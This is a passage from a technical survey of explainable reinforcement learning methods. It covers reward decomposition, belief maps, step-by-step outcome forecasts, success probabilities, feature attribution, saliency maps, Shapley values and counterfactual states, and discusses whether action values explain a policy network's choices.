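| Forced-action rollouts | A simulator that can return to a chosen state | Yes |
| Fitted Q evaluation for each component | Recorded component rewards and access to the policy | Yes, if the records contain similar actions |

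Estimating ten reward components takes no more rollouts than estimating one, because each run can record them all. The component differences may also take fewer runs to establish than the total difference. In the earlier rollout example, a total difference of 1 took 3,200 independent runs per action. If each component's returns vary as much as the total, the safety difference of 4 takes 200 runs per action, and the speed difference of −3 takes about 360. A developer could therefore establish that left is safer and right is faster long before knowing which is better overall.

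### What a component prefers

On the chart for the junction, right has the highest speed value, but a robot trained only for speed might still turn left. In SAC-D, all the components share one policy, so the speed value of 6 assumes that the robot turns right once and then follows its usual policy, which also takes safety into account. The left corridor might contain a shortcut that this policy avoids as too dangerous but that a robot trained only for speed would take.

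For the same reason, component values cannot be used to predict the effect of new weights. If the designer doubles the weight on speed, the values at the junction become 13 for left and 15 for right. These values are correct for the old policy under the new reward. But as MacGlashan and colleagues warn, the robot's behaviour would change after retraining, and the component values would change with it.

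Other systems, such as Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA), train each component's values as if the agent would afterwards pursue that component alone. Suppose a right turn leads to a lobby with two doors, one worth 10 for speed and 1 for safety, and the other worth 2 for speed and 9 for safety. HRA would value the lobby at 10 for speed and 9 for safety, a total of 19, although neither door gives more than 11. The agent chooses by adding up these numbers, so a chart of them accurately shows the basis for its choice, but it includes rewards that the agent cannot collect together. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that HRA does not converge to the best overall policy.

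*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* tested HRA's component bars in two user studies, one with agents driving on a motorway and one with Pac-Man agents. The agents had different priorities, such as changing lanes, speeding up or keeping to the right, and participants had to identify them. Participants saw either states chosen by HIGHLIGHTS or states the agent visited often, with or without the component bars. The bars helped participants identify the priorities more than HIGHLIGHTS did, though HIGHLIGHTS brought a further improvement when the agents' preferences differed only slightly. The agents were versions of DQN, so the bars showed the values the agents used to choose actions. The studies do not show how well people would use bars estimated separately for a policy network.

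### Belief maps

Reward components show what kind of reward an action brings but not where the agent will go. Yau and colleagues therefore train a belief map, H(s,a), beside the action values. It has an entry for every state and action, which gives the expected discounted number of future visits. After each step of Q-learning, the map changes by the same rule as the action value:

H(s,a) ← H(s,a) + η[1(s,a) + γH(s′,a*) − H(s,a)]

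Here η is the learning rate, a* is the best action in the next state, and 1(s,a) is a map with a 1 at the current state and action and 0 everywhere else. If the map and the action values both start at zero, multiplying each map entry by the reward for its state and action and summing the results gives the exact action value at every stage of training. This assumes that the values are stored in a table and that the reward depends only on the state and action. With neural networks, the result is no longer guaranteed because the weights start at random values.

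Yau and colleagues prove that action values are ambiguous with an example in which going up and going down both have a value of 2. The belief map for going up shows one visit to the upper state, and the map for going down shows one visit to the lower state, so a user can see which route each value represents.

The maps can also show what an agent has learned wrongly. In blackjack, Yau and colleagues trained one agent well and another on a small, fixed set of experience. The second agent stopped taking cards too early because, as its belief map showed, it overestimated the risk of going over 21.

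In Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the maps showed more uncertainty than simulations of the trained agent did. The physics is deterministic, so a simulation from one starting point always ends the same way. But the agent saw only 162 coarse categories of position and speed, and states in the same category can lead to many different futures. In Taxi, the maps at first overlaid several possible routes, then narrowed to one as the taxi approached its goal.

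Yau and colleagues write that their approach applies directly to on-policy methods, which learn from the current policy's own actions, but they did not test a policy-gradient agent. For an actor-critic agent, the update would use an action drawn from the policy instead of a*. A PPO agent could update its map alongside its V critic, with one map per state. REINFORCE has no critic, so a map could only average the visits that followed in each episode, as Yau and colleagues' Monte Carlo version does. These maps all explain a value estimate or a return, not the policy network's output probabilities.

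The developer must also decide on this before training begins, and the map can become very large. Yau and colleagues think it works best for small problems. For larger ones, they suggest mapping a short list of concepts that people understand, such as a pinned piece in chess, instead of every state.

### Outcomes step by step

A belief map adds up visits over the whole future, so it doesn't show when they happen. Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, predict each future step separately. The user chooses an outcome o, such as a reward or an event, and the method estimates its expected value h steps after the action:

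O_h(s,a) = E[oₕ | the agent takes a in s and then follows π]

If the outcome is 1 when an event happens and 0 otherwise, the predicted outcome at each step is the probability of the event at that step. For example, a display could show that the junction robot has an 80% chance of making its delivery three steps after turning left. If the outcome is the reward, the discounted predictions for all steps add up to the action value. The method can also predict each reward component over time, which would show that turning left lowers the speed reward now and raises the safety reward later.

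The obvious way to learn these predictions is to record what happened h steps after each action. But this requires runs in which the policy chose every later action, and those runs may contain few examples of the first action the user asks about. Ruggeri and colleagues instead learn the discounted total over a limited number of steps. If F_h is the total for the first h steps, the training target is

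F_h(s,a) = o + γF_{h−1}(s′,a′)

where a′ is an action drawn from the policy. The difference between two totals gives the outcome at a single step: O_h = (F_{h+1} − F_h)/γʰ. With γ = 0.9, totals of 0 for three steps and 0.583 for four give 0.583/0.729 = 0.8 for the outcome at h = 3.

The division magnifies errors in distant predictions. At h = 29, 0.9²⁹ is about 0.047, so an error of 0.01 in the difference becomes an error of about 0.21 in the predicted probability. Because each total covers a fixed number of steps, the method also works with γ = 1, which avoids the problem.

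This method suits policy-based agents because it works with stochastic policies and needs neither action values nor a critic. The developer needs a policy to query, recorded steps that include unusual actions, and a definition of each outcome. The developer can add the predictions after training, which isn't possible with a belief map.

Ruggeri and colleagues tested the method on a version of Taxi with fuel and traffic. Each move used one unit of fuel and failed 10% of the time. The policy, learned with Q-learning, was close to optimal. With 10 units of fuel, the predictions showed the taxi collecting its passenger after 4 or 5 steps and finishing after 9 or 10. With 9 units, they showed it refuelling first and collecting the passenger only from about step 18. Comparing the two predictions revealed a threshold in the policy between 9 and 10 units of fuel, which neither action value would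 have shown.

In another state, the best move led to a quick pickup but carried a roughly 0.5 probability of running out of fuel at step 6. A developer who finds this risk unacceptable can increase the penalty for running out.

Ruggeri and colleagues compared the predictions with exact answers, which they could calculate because the environment was small. The mean squared errors were all below 0.001, which corresponds to a typical error of at most 2 to 3 percentage points. The worst errors, averaged across ten runs, were much larger, reaching 0.28 for actions the policy chose and 0.78 for other actions. An explanation of why the taxi did not take another route could therefore be badly wrong in a few states, even though the average error is small. The researchers suggest adding confidence intervals in future work.

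Users can also misread correct predictions. A 50% chance of refuelling at each of two steps could mean that the taxi always refuels exactly once, or that half the time it refuels twice. The method gives the probability for each step but doesn't show how the steps are connected.

### Turning action values into a chance of success

People with no knowledge of reinforcement learning may find a single percentage easier to understand than any of these charts. Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable robotic systems*, propose explaining an action by its chance of reaching the goal, for example 73.6% for a left turn. One of their methods calculates the percentage directly from the action value:

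P̂(s,a) = ½ log₁₀(Q(s,a)/R) + 1

R is the reward for completing the task, and the method limits the result to between 0 and 1. In a random environment, it also multiplies the result by 1 minus the degree of randomness.

The formula's derivation assumes that a robot receives a single reward, at its goal. If discounting applies n times before the reward arrives, Q ≈ Rγⁿ, so n can be calculated from Q, R and γ. Because n is a distance rather than a probability, Cruz and colleagues use a base-10 logarithm to convert it to a number between 0 and 1. They chose the constants ½ and 1 to make the curve resemble the results of their other methods.

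The conversion can fail in both directions. Suppose that γ = 0.9, success earns 1 and failure earns 0:

| Situation | Q | Formula | True chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot always succeeds, after 10 discounted steps | 0.349 | 77% | 100% |
| The robot always succeeds, after 44 discounted steps | 0.0097 | 0% | 100% |
| The next move succeeds or fails with equal chance | 0.5 | 85% | 50% |

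Changing γ to 0.99 would raise the first result from 77% to 98%, although the robot's behaviour would be the same.

Cruz and colleagues tested the formula on a robot that moves through six rooms and compared its results with counted successes. The mean squared errors were below 0.01, which means a typical error was at most about 10 percentage points. This is weak support for the formula, because they had shaped it to fit such curves and all the routes were short. In a task where a robot arm sorts objects from camera images, the formula gave 59% for grabbing an object and 38% for moving left, but they had no counts to check these figures against.

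Ayala, Cruz and colleagues (2021) applied the formula to Space Invaders in *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Introspection in a Non-episodic Task*. They trained nine agents for 50 million steps with Rainbow, an extended version of DQN. The task has no final reward, so they set R to the largest reward available in a single step. The average action values at the start of the game ranged from 6.85 to 7.15, and the formula turned them into success probabilities from 0.678 to 0.688. Ayala and colleagues acknowledge that such similar numbers would be hard to use to explain why the agent preferred one action. They suggest that the agent may be able to complete the task whichever action it takes first.

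The narrow range also follows from the formula. The largest difference between two actions' probabilities is ½ log₁₀(7.15/6.85) = 0.009, whatever the value of R. The general level of the probabilities depends entirely on R. The published figures match an R of about 30, the points for an alien ship in the top row. The game also has a bonus ship worth 200 points, and setting R to 200 would have reduced every probability to about 0.27. It is unclear what event these percentages refer to, since the researchers applied the formula to a task without a defined end.

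Negative action values cause another difficulty because they have no logarithm. Schroeter, Cruz and Wermter (2022), in *Introspection-based Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Episodic and Non-episodic Scenarios*, solve this by rescaling the values recorded in each state to span the range from just above 0 to R. The highest value in a state therefore always becomes a success probability of nearly 100%. In their simulation of a drone searching for a mailbox, moving left from one corner scored 97% and moving right scored 88%. Schroeter and colleagues concede that an agent that has failed to learn the task could still report a high chance of success.

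These percentages appeal to users. Cruz, Young and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios*, asked 228 people to rate the usefulness of explanations for a robot's actions. Non-experts rated explanations with success probabilities higher than explanations with action values. But participants rated how useful the explanations seemed, not whether the numbers were correct. Persuasive numbers need more checking because users are unlikely to notice errors in them.

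### Estimating success without action values

A policy-based agent doesn't need the formula, because the other two methods by Cruz and colleagues use only recorded results. The simpler one counts how often the robot took an action in a state and calculates the share of those times that the episode ended in success. After 50 episodes in the six-room task, these shares were 48% for going left from the first room, 70% for going right and 64% for staying.

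The counts cover all of training, so the failures of early policies lower the estimated success rate long after the robot has improved. To explain a finished policy, the developer should restart the counts once training ends. A success rate of 80% estimated from 100 visits has a standard error of 4 percentage points. The table of counts also becomes too large when states rarely repeat, and rare actions again lack data. If a simulator is available, forced-action rollouts can supply the missing counts.

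The second method learns a success estimate, P, alongside the policy:

P(s,a) ← P(s,a) + η[φ + P(s′,a′) − P(s,a)]

The flag φ is 1 when the robot completes the task and 0 otherwise, and a′ is the action the policy takes next. When the episode ends, there is no next state, so P(s′,a′) is 0. This is an ordinary value update with γ = 1 and a reward of 1 for success. Each episode's return is therefore 1 or 0, so the expected return is the probability of success.

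In the six-room task with random moves, these estimates settled slightly above the counts. Cruz and colleagues attribute this to the lack of discounting, but the counts do not discount either. A more likely reason is that the counts still include old failures.

For a PPO agent, a developer can train a second V critic in the same way and use one-step lookahead to compare actions. The agent's usual critic can't replace it if the rewards include shaping or penalties, or if training discounts them. Some language models are trained with only an undiscounted reward of 1 for a correct answer, so their critic, if they have one, already estimates the probability of success.

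The estimate is a true probability only if the critic is accurate, the policy stays the same and success can happen only once per episode. If an episode could go on forever, the developer should define success as finishing within a time limit and include the remaining time in the critic's input. The estimate is easy to check because the robot should succeed about 80% of the time from states where the critic gives 80%.

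An explanation based on the probability of success can give the wrong reason for an action, even when the probability is correct. Suppose a left turn leads to a delivery 96% of the time and a right turn 90% of the time, but the right turn is much faster. A robot trained to value speed may turn right. The explanation "I turned right because it had the best chance of success" would then be false, and the user would need to see the reward components to understand the choice.

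### Asking for explanations in plain language

*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses five language-model agents to answer users' questions about a trained policy. One chooses an explanation tool, one explains the result, and the other three write, check and correct any code the tool needs. Kim and colleagues tested the system on a SAC agent that controls the water levels in four connected tanks. With GPT-4.1, the system matched questions to the right tool 96.7% of the time. This figure doesn't measure the accuracy of the answers.

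To explain expected outcomes, TalkToAgent breaks down the future reward by component and by time. A language model reads the reward function's code and rewrites it to return each component separately. The system then simulates the policy from the chosen state and action and records the component rewards at each step. This method needs a trained policy network, a simulator and the reward code, but no critic, action probabilities or retraining. Kim and colleagues expect it to work with other policy-based and actor-critic methods, and none of these requirements is specific to SAC.

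The simulation shows what the policy will do, not what the agent learned to expect during training. If the policy or the environment is random, one simulated future may be unrepresentative, so the system would have to average many runs to estimate expected rewards.

The rewritten reward function is another possible source of error. Suppose the penalty is the square of the combined error in two tanks, (e₁ + e₂)². Expanding it gives e₁² + e₂² + 2e₁e₂, and the last term depends on the errors in both tanks. A language model could assign that term to either tank or divide it between them, and each choice would produce a different chart. The system has an agent that checks whether generated code matches the request. A developer can add a stricter test by running the old and new reward functions on the same recorded steps and confirming that the components add up to the original reward. This would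 detect a missing or altered term, but not show how to divide a shared one.

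## Explaining by input features and counterfactual states

Reward components and outcome forecasts describe what an action leads to. A user may instead want to know what in the robot's input made it turn left at the junction. Feature attribution answers this by scoring how much each input feature, such as an obstacle or a patch of the camera image, contributed to a number the network computes. Counterfactual methods answer it by showing a similar state where the robot would act differently. Many of these methods work without action values, but their results depend on which of the network's outputs they use.

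### Which number to attribute

Suppose an obstacle partly blocks the right-hand corridor and the lights are on. The policy network's logits are 3 for left, 2 for right and −5 for waiting. Without the obstacle, the logit for right would be 4. The lights don't affect the logits. A second network is identical, except that it adds 5 to all three logits whenever the lights are on. The softmax cancels this shift, so both robots behave the same way.

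The simplest attribution is the change in a number when a feature is present instead of absent:

| Number | Obstacle, both networks | Lights, first network | Lights, second network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of left | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Logit of left minus logit of right | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Log-probability of left | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability of left | 0.46 | 0 | 0 |

Attributing the logit of left to the input features gives two wrong results. The obstacle raised the probability of turning left from 0.269 to 0.731, but it did so by lowering the logit of right, so it gets no credit. In the second network, the lights get credit for a decision they did not affect.

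Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show that adding the same function of the input to every logit changes the logits' gradients but not the classifier's output. They conclude that individual logits are "meaningless on their own". *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the problem using Grad-CAM, which draws heat maps of the image regions that matter to a classifier. Altering a network in this way changed the heat map based on logits, while the one based on probabilities stayed the same. Srinivas and Fleuret note that logit gradients usually look sensible in ordinary classifiers, so this distortion is possible but not certain. PPO's policy objective depends only on the probabilities, so it does not prevent such shifts in the logits.

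Probabilities have a different weakness, since they barely change when the policy is already nearly certain. If a feature raises the log-odds of left against right from 6 to 10, the probability of turning left rises only from 0.9975 to 0.99995. The feature scores 4 on the logit difference but 0.002 on the probability. The log-probability of left also changes by only 0.002, though log-probabilities do help with rare actions. A feature that makes waiting ten times as likely, from 0.0002 to 0.002, scores 0.002 on the probability and 2.3 on the log-probability.

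In *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) generally prefer probabilities, but suggest logits for methods whose gradients vanish when a probability is close to 1. They also tried log-probabilities on image classifiers and, with few exceptions, saw no noticeable difference from probabilities.

A theorem in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) shows how the two kinds of score are related. For Grad-CAM, it gives

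E(probability of a) = π(a) Σ_b π(b) [E(logit of a) − E(logit of b)]

where E is the heat map for the number in brackets and b runs over the other actions. A heat map for a probability is therefore a weighted sum of heat maps for logit differences. At the junction, the comparison of left with right has a weight of 0.731 × 0.269 = 0.197, while the comparison with waiting has a weight of only 0.00018. A map for the probability of left says almost nothing about why the robot didn't wait.

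A developer can avoid these problems by attributing the difference between the chosen action's logit and the logit of the alternative the user asks about. This equals the difference between the two actions' log-probabilities, so the developer can compute it even if the program reports only log-probabilities. For a Gaussian policy, the natural quantity to attribute is the mean, such as the mean steering angle.

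Action values can also mislead, because each output of a value-based agent combines the value of the state with the value of the action, as *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) points out. If a full battery adds 5 to every action value, attributing 5 to the battery is correct for the predicted return but irrelevant to the choice of action. The action gap removes this shared part. Where the identity between log-probabilities and action values holds, attributing α times the logit difference gives the same result as attributing the action gap, provided the identity also holds for the altered inputs, which the robot may never have encountered in training.

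### Blurring parts of the screen

A saliency map marks the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made such maps for A3C agents, which have one network with outputs for both the policy and the state value. Their method blurs a small region of the latest frame, runs the network again and compares the outputs with the originals. It computes two scores for each region:

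S_π = ½ ‖z − z′‖² and S_V = ½ (V − V′)²

Here z and z′ are the logits before and after blurring, and V and V′ are the corresponding state values. The method tests one position every 5 pixels, so an 80 × 80 frame takes 256 extra runs through the network. It needs no action values, and a developer who has discarded the critic can still compute S_π.

Greydanus and colleagues chose logits over probabilities because the maps were sharper, but with logits, the policy score can change when every logit shifts by the same amount, even though the probabilities stay the same. In the second junction network, the lights would score ½ × (25 + 25 + 25) = 37.5 and the obstacle ½ × 4 = 2. Subtracting the average logit from each logit before comparing them reduces the lights' score to 0 and the obstacle's to 1.3.

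The maps for the policy and the critic usually highlighted very different regions. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, the trained policy's map highlighted the ball and paddle, while the critic's map highlighted the corner where the agent could tunnel through the wall. In Space Invaders, the policy's map highlighted a target first, and the critic's map highlighted it later, just before the reward. A map of the critic therefore can't substitute for a map of the policy.

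Greydanus and colleagues also tested the method in a case where the right answer was known. They trained some agents to imitate an expert, with pixels at the top of the screen that revealed the expert's most likely action. Control agents saw random values in those pixels. The two kinds of agent played indistinguishably, but the maps clearly showed which ones relied on the hints. Of 31 students, 35.5% identified the control agent as the more robust one after watching videos, and 58.1% did so after also seeing the maps. This is good evidence that the maps can reveal a strong dependence on one region, though real dependences may be weaker and more spread out.

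### SARFA

The policy score S_π covers all the actions at once, so it can highlight something that affects only an action the agent didn't take. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, introduced SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution) to explain the chosen action alone. It works in four steps:

1. Turn the action values into a distribution P with a softmax, before and after removing a feature.
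2. Compute Δp, the fall in the chosen action's share of P.
3. Leave out the chosen action, rescale the other shares to sum to 1, and measure how much removing the feature changes them, using the KL divergence D. Then K = 1/(1 + D), which is 1 if the other actions keep their relative shares.
4. Combine the two as a harmonic mean, S = 2KΔp/(K + Δp), which is low if either is low.

At the junction, the chosen action is left and the action values are (10, 9, 2). The table compares SARFA with an earlier score by Iyer and colleagues, the fall in the chosen action's value:

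| Feature removed | New action values | Iyer and colleagues | Δp | K | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle on the right | (10, 11, 2) | 0 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Full battery | (5, 4, −3) | 5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| "No waiting" sign | (10, 9, 10) | 0 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.23 |

SARFA correctly ranks the obstacle above the battery. Its low score for the sign is more debatable, because the sign is irrelevant if a user asks why the robot preferred left over right, but it is the whole answer if the user asks why the robot didn't wait.

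A developer can use SARFA with a policy network by replacing P with the policy's own probabilities. Δp then measures how much the feature changes the probability that the agent takes the action. This removes an arbitrary choice, because the original softmax has a temperature of 1 whatever the scale of the rewards. If every reward were 10 times as large, the obstacle's score would rise from 0.63 to almost 1, although a value-based agent would make the same choices.

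After this replacement, Δp no longer measures a change in relative expected reward, and it hides influence when the chosen action's probability is close to 1. In that case, K depends only on very small probabilities, which are often inaccurate. Applying the softmax a second time would also be a mistake. With three actions, a softmax of the probabilities can never exceed 0.58, so even a certain choice would look doubtful.

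Puri and colleagues write that they assume access only to Q(s,a) in all their experiments, but for Atari they used Greydanus and colleagues' A3C agents, which output a policy and a state value. Something else must therefore have replaced Q, and anyone reproducing the Atari maps would have to find out what was used.

In the main user study of SARFA, 40 chess players solved puzzles with or without saliency maps for the move chosen by Stockfish, a chess program that searches ahead. Players solved 72% of the puzzles with SARFA, 57% without a map, 41% with Greydanus and colleagues' method and 25% with Iyer and colleagues'. SARFA's maps highlighted pieces involved in the correct move, so they served as hints. The study shows that SARFA can pick out useful pieces, but it didn't test whether players understood how the program chose its move. SARFA works by removing pieces, so it can't show that an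 empty square mattered.

### Shapley values for behaviour, performance and predictions

Removing one feature at a time can miss features that work together. If either of two warning signs is enough to stop the robot, removing one has no effect, so both score zero. Shapley values, from game theory, handle this by revealing the features one by one in every possible order and averaging the change that each feature brings:

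φᵢ = Σ_C [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)]

Here n is the number of features, C is a set of features that excludes i, and v(C) is the quantity being explained when only the features in C are known. The scores add up to the difference between v when all the features are known and v when none are.

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, argue that earlier applications had not worked out what their scores meant. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, distinguish three things to explain, which have different requirements:

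| Explained | Number split among the features | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Probability of an action | The policy and recorded states |
| Outcomes, or performance | Expected return when the agent acts without some features | The policy, recorded states and a way to measure returns |
| Predictions | Estimated V or Q | A critic or Q network and recorded states |

For behaviour, v(C) is the average probability of the action over the states that match the known features, weighted by how often the policy visits them. Action probabilities suit this calculation because their average is still a probability. The 2023 paper notes that discrete actions cannot be averaged, since there is no action halfway between turning left and waiting.

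One of its examples is a grid where the agent should always go north. Going north has an action value of 8 in the two squares that are two steps from the goal, and 9 in the two squares that are one step away. If the agent's position is unknown, the prediction is the average, 8.5. Revealing that the agent is in the lower row reduces the prediction to 8, whether or not its column is known. The row therefore has a Shapley value of −0.5 for the prediction. But the row contributes nothing to behaviour or performance, because the agent goes north everywhere and would earn the same return without the row as an input.

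A feature can also influence an agent's behaviour without affecting its performance. In another example, an agent in a city turns left if it sees a road sign and right otherwise, and both routes are equally short. If the sign is present on half of its visits, seeing it raises the probability of turning left from 0.5 to 1. The sign explains the turn completely but contributes nothing to performance. The policy network alone is enough to identify the sign's influence on behaviour, but not to show that the sign has no effect on the return.

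The number of feature sets doubles with each added feature. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, estimate that exact calculation for performance is practical only up to about 20 features. The PPO bike-sharing agent that EARL explains has 38 features, which would mean about 275 billion sets. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) develops approximations for all three kinds of explanation, which make larger problems manageable but introduce errors.

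### Tests of saliency maps

People often infer an agent's strategy from a saliency map. Greydanus and colleagues saw that their Pong agent attended to its own paddle and hardly at all to the approaching ball, and concluded that it had learned a fixed sequence of moves against a predictable opponent. One could test this by changing the ball's path and checking whether the agent still makes the same moves.

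Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, used such interventions to test claims based on three types of saliency map in Atari games. They found that the explanations people derive from the maps are often subjective and impossible to falsify, and concluded that the maps are better for exploring than for explaining. On this view, a developer can use a map to form hypotheses but still has to test them by changing the game and watching the agent.

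Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, tested whether people can identify an agent's goal from explanations. They trained DQN agents to play Ms. Pacman with four reward functions: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life quickly. Each of 100 participants saw explanations from four methods and had to identify the agent's goal, which random guessing would get right 25% of the time.

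| Method | What the user sees | Needs value estimates | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset Similarity Explanation | Video of a similar moment in training and what followed | No | 53.0% |
| TRD Summarisation | Expected reward at each of the next 40 steps | Yes, split by time step | 34.9% |
| Optimal Action Description | The next action in words | No | 28.7% |
| SARFA | Saliency map for the next action | Yes, in its original form | 22.5% |

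The most successful method needs only recordings, which a developer can also keep for a PPO agent. TRD Summarisation did well mainly on the goal of losing a life (50.5%), the only one with negative rewards. With SARFA, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. The comparison puts SARFA at a disadvantage because the method is meant to explain a single action, not a long-term aim. All the agents were DQNs, so the study also did not test a version of SARFA that uses policy outputs.

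Participants were often overconfident, and their ratings of how well they understood an explanation did not correlate with their accuracy. When the explanation described the next action, accuracy fell as confidence rose. A method's popularity with users is therefore poor evidence that it works.

### Counterfactual states

At the junction, a counterfactual state might be the same scene without the obstacle, where the robot turns right. To find such a state, a program must be able to check which action the agent would take in other states, but it doesn't need action values.

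*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* tests two approaches with its EARL library. One of them, GANterfactual-RL, groups recorded states by the agent's action, then trains a generator to turn a state from one group into a realistic state from another. A second network learns to tell generated states from real ones, which helps the generator produce more realistic states.

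RACCER searches a simulator for states that the agent could reach. It looks for a path that is short, likely under the agent's policy, and reliable even if the environment is random. One version uses tree search, and two others use an evolutionary algorithm. RACCER-Advance looks for future changes that would lead to another decision, while RACCER-Rewind looks for changes to the recent past. A policy network directly outputs the probabilities needed to judge whether a path is likely.

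The researchers applied all four versions to 100 states of the PPO agent that moves bicycles between stations:

| Method | Preparation | Time per explanation | Features changed | Plausible results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | About 14 hours | Under 1 ms | 69% | 82% |
| RACCER, tree search | None | 191 s | 31% | 100% |
| RACCER-Advance | None | 35 s | 57% | 100% |
| RACCER-Rewind | None | 71 s | 59% | 100% |

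Each method found a counterfactual for 99% of the states. The generator sometimes produced impossible states, such as a station holding more bicycles than its capacity, whereas the search methods only visit states that the simulator can produce.

Even the best result changed about 12 of the 38 features, which makes it hard for a user to tell which change mattered. The researchers also accepted any change among about 250 possible actions, so moving five bicycles instead of six counts as a different decision, although few users would ask about it. They did not test the explanations on users.

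*STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) finds the smallest changes to a state that change the policy's action. The method treats the state as a list of discrete variables. Starting from the state to be explained, it changes one variable by one step at a time and queries the policy for its action in each new state. The connected set of states where the action stays the same is the robustness region, and the nearest states with a different action are the minimal counterfactuals. The search is exact for the chosen variables and needs only query access to the policy.

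When a trained agent in Taxi picked up its passenger, the robustness region had only 3 states, which differed in the passenger's destination. This makes sense because a pickup only works at the passenger's location. In a case where the agent should move south, it wrongly moved north halfway through training, and the region had 1 state. By the end of training it moved south, and the region had 125 states. A PPO agent in a small grid world had a region of 16 states in one position and 2 in another, where almost any change to the state made it stop moving forward.

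A small region can therefore indicate either precision or fragility, and the user has to know the task to tell which. The region's size also depends on how the user defines the variables. If the junction robot ignores its battery level, recording the level in 100 steps instead of 4 makes the region 25 times as large without changing the policy.

### When the agent samples its action

Elashkin and Grumberg assume a deterministic policy, which the phrase "a different action would be chosen" also implies. But the junction robot turns right 27% of the time even when the state doesn't change. If a search samples one action in each state it visits, it will almost certainly mistake a random draw for a counterfactual. Across 20 states with the same probabilities as the junction, there is a 99.8% chance that at least one draw differs from left.

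There are several ways to define a different choice for a stochastic policy:

- The most probable action changes. This gives the same answer every time, but a shift in the probability of left from 0.51 to 0.49 counts, while a fall from 0.95 to 0.55 doesn't. It is also the wrong test if the robot happened to turn right, because left was already the most probable action.
- The probability of the action taken falls by more than a chosen amount. This also works if the robot took an unlikely action, but the user has to choose the threshold.
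- The same random number leads to another action. If the robot turns left whenever a number between 0 and 1 is below 0.731, and would do so below 0.5 in another state, the two choices differ for 23% of random numbers. This addresses one particular turn, but requires the program to store the random number and can depend on the order in which it lists the actions.

The second definition is the most informative for most users, provided that the dashboard shows both probabilities. The statement "Without the obstacle, the robot would turn left 27% of the time instead of 73%" is accurate whichever way the robot turned. With a Gaussian policy, almost every sampled action differs slightly from the last, so explanations should compare the action distributions, for example by checking whether the mean steering angle moves by more than 10 degrees.

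Sometimes a pattern of behaviour needs explaining even when no single action does. Rachum and colleagues describe a music service that plays the same song in response to 10% of requests, which is strange even though the song may suit any one request perfectly well. They propose explaining a measure of behaviour, such as an action's average probability over a fixed set of situations. Computing such a measure requires only the policy's probabilities, not simulated runs, and existing methods such as Shapley values could split it among the input features. They define the measures and outline these adaptations, but have not yet implemented them.

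## Whether action values explain a policy network's choice

Suppose a developer has run thousands of simulations and knows that turning left at the junction is worth 10 and turning right is worth 9. If the policy-based robot turns left, the higher value of left may not be why it did so, even though both values are correct.

### The argument and its objections

The argument against "because" runs as follows:

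1. A faithful explanation reports what produced the action.
2. In a value-based agent, a comparison of action values produces the action.
3. In a policy-based agent, the policy network and a random draw produce the action, and the critic plays no part.
4. Action values therefore describe the consequences of a policy-based agent's action, or the history of its training, but not its decision.

Changing a DQN's output for right from 9 to 11 makes the robot turn right, but setting every output of a PPO critic to zero doesn't change how often the robot turns left.

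Some agents combine the two designs. AlphaZero, a program that plays board games, has a network that outputs both a policy and a value, and it uses both to search possible moves before it plays. Its value estimates help produce the move, so the argument applies only to agents that act directly from the policy network.

Many users may not care what produced the action. A warehouse manager who asks whether the robot should have turned right wants to know where each turn leads, and action values are a good answer. But the manager may make mistakes when using the same values to predict what the robot will do. Suppose the policy network has learned to turn left whenever the corridor lights are on, and the lights were on throughout training. If a closed door reduces the value of turning left to 3, a manager who believes the robot compares values will expect it to turn right, but it will still turn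 left as long as the lights are on. A dashboard can avoid this confusion by stating that a left turn leads to 1 more unit of reward, without adding that this is why the robot turned.

Action values may also explain less about a DQN than the argument assumes, because only their order affects the choice and they may predict reward poorly. But the DQN acts on its own outputs, so even when they are wrong, they explain its action better than accurate values from simulations would.

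O'Donoghue and colleagues show that actor-critic methods can be read as methods for fitting action values, which is a reason to doubt that the two kinds of agent are so different. If the policy is a softmax of some quantity W divided by α, a slightly modified action-value method makes the same updates to W as an actor-critic method. On this reading, a policy network's choice does depend on a comparison of something like values, namely its own logits. This is a reason to show users the logits rather than the critic's output. Without an entropy bonus, however, the logits need not settle at any particular values.

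The most natural objection is that the critic shaped the policy. How far this is true depends on the training method. REINFORCE can use a critic as a baseline, b(s), which it subtracts from the return. *Policy Gradient Methods*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, proves that a baseline has no effect on the average update, provided that it is the same for every action:

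Σₐ b(s) ∇π(a|s) = b(s) ∇ Σₐ π(a|s) = b(s) ∇1 = 0

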